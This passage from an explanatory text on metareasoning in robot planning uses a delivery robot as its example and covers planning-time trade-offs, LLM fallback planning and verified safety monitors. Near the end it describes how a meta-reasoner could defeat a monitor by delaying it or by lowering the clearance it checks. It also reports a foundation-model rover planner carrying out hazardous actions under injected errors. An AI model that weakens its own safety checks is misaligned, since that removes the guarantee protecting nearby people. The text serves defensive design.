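After 2.5 seconds, the slowed robot has covered 3.25 m instead of 5 m, so the extra planning time has delayed it by about 0.9 seconds, plus the time it takes to speed up again. Stopping at once would have added about 0.6 seconds to the delay by that point and could have surprised someone walking behind. If the planner needed 14 seconds, as GPT-4o did when it judged videos of robots, the robot would have to slow to about 0.23 m/s and might as well stop.

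The planner should also predict where the robot will be when planning finishes and start the route from there. By then the robot will be 1.75 m from the cart and moving at 1 m/s, so a route that starts from 5 m away at 2 m/s would be useless.

A robot can sometimes keep planning without slowing down. If the direct route and the detour share the next 10 m of clear corridor, the robot can drive for five seconds before it has to choose between them. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, study two choices that arise when a robot plans while it acts. It must decide when to stay put and plan further, if it can do so safely, and how many steps of an unfinished plan to commit to. A delivery robot that has worked out "reverse, turn, drive to the junction" could commit to all three steps and plan the rest on the way, but it will have to drive back if the junction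 turns out to be the wrong way. In several benchmark problems, weighing these choices carefully got the agent to its goal sooner than the best earlier method did.

### How much computing is enough

Many planners are anytime algorithms, which find a rough plan quickly and improve it for as long as they run. The meta-reasoner has to decide when to stop them. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Planning for longer is likely to improve the rover's decision, but the storm gets closer in the meantime.

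A simple rule is to continue if the next second of planning should improve the plan by more than that second costs. This can stop too early. Suppose the delivery robot is standing still, so each second of planning adds one second of delay, and its planner improves like this:

| Planning time | Delay on the best route so far | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 40 s | 41 s |
| 2 s | 40 s | 42 s |
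| 3 s | 20 s | 23 s |
| 4 s | 20 s | 24 s |

The simple rule stops after one second because the next second brings no improvement, so it never finds the shortcut that would have saved 18 seconds. Researchers call such a rule myopic.

A meta-reasoner can look further ahead if it knows how the planner usually behaves. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes learn performance profiles from records of past planning. These profiles predict the value of the planner's current solution from the time spent so far and the state of the planning algorithm. The paper presents the result as the first non-myopic metareasoning algorithm for planning with Markov decision processes.

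A meta-reasoner can also change how the planner searches. In *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) used deep reinforcement learning both to stop a planner and to adjust its settings while it ran. They report good results with Anytime A*, which searches for routes, and RRT*, which plans motions. With A*, for example, a greedy setting finds some route quickly, while a careful one takes longer and finds a shorter route. A delivery robot with 1.5 seconds left needs the greedy setting, but if it has stopped safely, it has time for the careful one.

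*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) trains an agent to choose when, where and how to think. Where it thinks matters because waiting is safer or incurs a smaller penalty in some places than in others. The delivery robot could drive on to an alcove before starting a long search, so that it doesn't block a fire doorway. The method outperformed several baselines on two families of test problems.

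Deciding how long to think takes time too, and so does deciding whether to spend that time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* points out that this leads to an infinite regress. It responds by using fast approximations at the meta-level and accepting that they will sometimes be wrong. The paper also defines a metareasoning gap, which measures how much metareasoning could help in a given problem. Suppose that always slowing to 1 m/s and planning for 2.5 seconds delays the delivery robot by an average of 4 seconds per cart, and that a perfect choice of planning time would reduce the average delay to 3.5 seconds. A meta-reasoner that took 0.6 seconds to decide would then increase the total delay even if it never made a mistake, so the designers should keep the fixed rule.

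### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

Large language models can interpret scenes that no engineer anticipated, but they are too slow to run in the control loop. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector that turns each observation into an embedding (a list of numbers from a language model) and checks whether the observation is anomalous. If it is, a slower language model reasons about the scene and picks a fallback plan. Until that model responds, the controller restricts the robot to movements that keep all the fallback plans possible.

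This restriction makes the slow model usable. Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 2 m/s, with a side corridor 4 m ahead and a strange object on the floor 8 m ahead. It could turn into the corridor or stop in front of the object, and the language model needs three seconds to choose. At full speed, the robot would pass the corridor after two seconds and could no longer turn into it. If it slows to 1 m/s, it reaches the corridor after 3.25 seconds, a quarter of a second after the answer arrives.

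The arrangement also reduces the delay from false alarms. If the language model classifies the object as a harmless balloon after three seconds, the robot has lost 1.1 seconds plus the time it takes to speed up again, which is less than it would have lost by stopping fully. The detector can therefore be more sensitive than one that stops the robot at every alarm, as long as it doesn't go off so often that the robot runs at half speed most of the time.

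This keeps the robot safe only if the detector flags the anomaly, because the slow language model is never run on scenes that look normal. At least one fallback also has to work wherever the robot ends up. If the language model chooses badly, the robot will carry out a poor plan, but one that the controller had kept feasible.

### How a meta-reasoner goes wrong

Errors in the chain compound. Suppose the monitor raises its alarm in time for 90% of dangerous encounters, the robot has a suitable response for 90% of those, and the meta-reasoner picks that response in 90% of those cases. The robot then responds properly in only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of dangerous encounters, although each part looks fairly reliable by itself.

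A meta-reasoner that combines alarms can also become far too confident if it treats them as independent evidence. In the earlier example, one delivery in 1,000 is dangerous and only about 1.9% of alarms are correct. If three alarms in a row are treated as independent, each multiplies the odds of a collision by 19 (95% divided by 5%), which raises the estimated chance to 87%. But false alarms cluster, and an odd-looking doorway could trigger all three. The true chance may then still be close to 1.9%, and the robot would brake hard unnecessarily. The same mistake can hide a real danger. If a camera misses the cart three times for the same reason, the meta-reasoner would wrongly conclude that the corridor is clear.

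When the right response isn't on its list, a cost-minimising meta-reasoner picks the least bad of the wrong ones, usually without any sign that something is missing. The self-driving car hands such cases to its driver, but a delivery robot has nobody on board, so it has to stop before it asks for help.

The meta-reasoner's profiles of the other processes can also go out of date. If an update to the overtaking process lowers its success rate from 95% to 80%, the meta-reasoner will keep using it too often until somebody measures its profile again. A planner that took 2.5 seconds in the laboratory may also take four seconds on a robot whose processor is busy with camera images, and then slowing to 1 m/s no longer gives it enough time.

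Molnar (2024), in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, looks at failures caused by interactions between a robot's parts. A path planner that is perfect in theory can still fail because of how it interacts with the robot's perception, mapping and goal planning. Molnar proposes metareasoning as a remedy, but a meta-reasoner is another part that can interact badly with the rest.

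### Giving a verified monitor the last word

All these errors can make the robot late. Whether they can also make it hit someone depends on what checks the meta-reasoner's commands before they reach the motors. If a verified monitor makes the final check on every command, as in the Simplex switch, the robot stays in the safe set even if the meta-reasoner's beliefs are wrong, its ratings are miscalibrated or its training was flawed. The guarantee still depends on the motion model, the state estimate and the backup controller.

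The meta-reasoner can break the guarantee in two ways, and designers have to rule out both. First, it can delay the monitor. If a planner takes up the whole processor for half a second, the robot travels 1 m unchecked, so the monitor and the backup controller need reserved computing time. If no command arrives in time, the monitor should let the backup controller act, as it does when it rejects a command. Second, the meta-reasoner can change what the monitor checks. It can be allowed to lower the robot's top speed, but if it is also allowed to reduce the required clearance when a delivery is late, the guarantee covers only the reduced clearance.

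When the monitor rejects a manoeuvre as unsafe, the meta-reasoner should propose a different one, or the robot won't get past the cart. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) builds this into arbitration graphs, a framework for choosing among a robot's behaviours, by adding a verification step and layers of fallbacks. The robot carries out only the commands that pass verification. On the delivery robot, the graph might first select overtaking, reject it because the gap is too narrow, and then try the detour. The last fallback would be to stop. If each check takes 20 ms, the robot can check four options in 80 ms, within one control step of 100 ms. With a longer list, it would need to stop checking partway and brake.

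*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests how much the final rule for acting matters when the reasoning that leads to it is unreliable. The paper uses a foundation model to plan for a rover and introduces errors into the planner's proposals, the rover's records and its observations. Under the rule FF-Replan, the rover carried out the proposed action at all 21 decision points in the full-system runs. Eight of these actions were hazardous. In six, the rover handed an item over onto an occupied stand, and in two it removed an item from an equipment bay that was still powered.

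A more cautious rule, AKR, acts optimistically only when an action is reversible. It carried out no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with observation error rates between 0.1% and 2%, a range that includes the 0.72% measured on the rover. Each error rate was tested in 1,000 trials, so the true rate of hazardous actions at each could still be as high as about 0.3%. The paper attributes AKR's safety entirely to how it handles irreversible actions, so its optimism about reversible ones did not make it less safe.

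The delivery robot could use the same distinction. The meta-reasoner can choose a corridor quickly and on little evidence, because a wrong turn is reversible. Before driving through a gap between a cart and a patient, an action it can't reverse, the robot should slow down, look again and let the monitor check the result.
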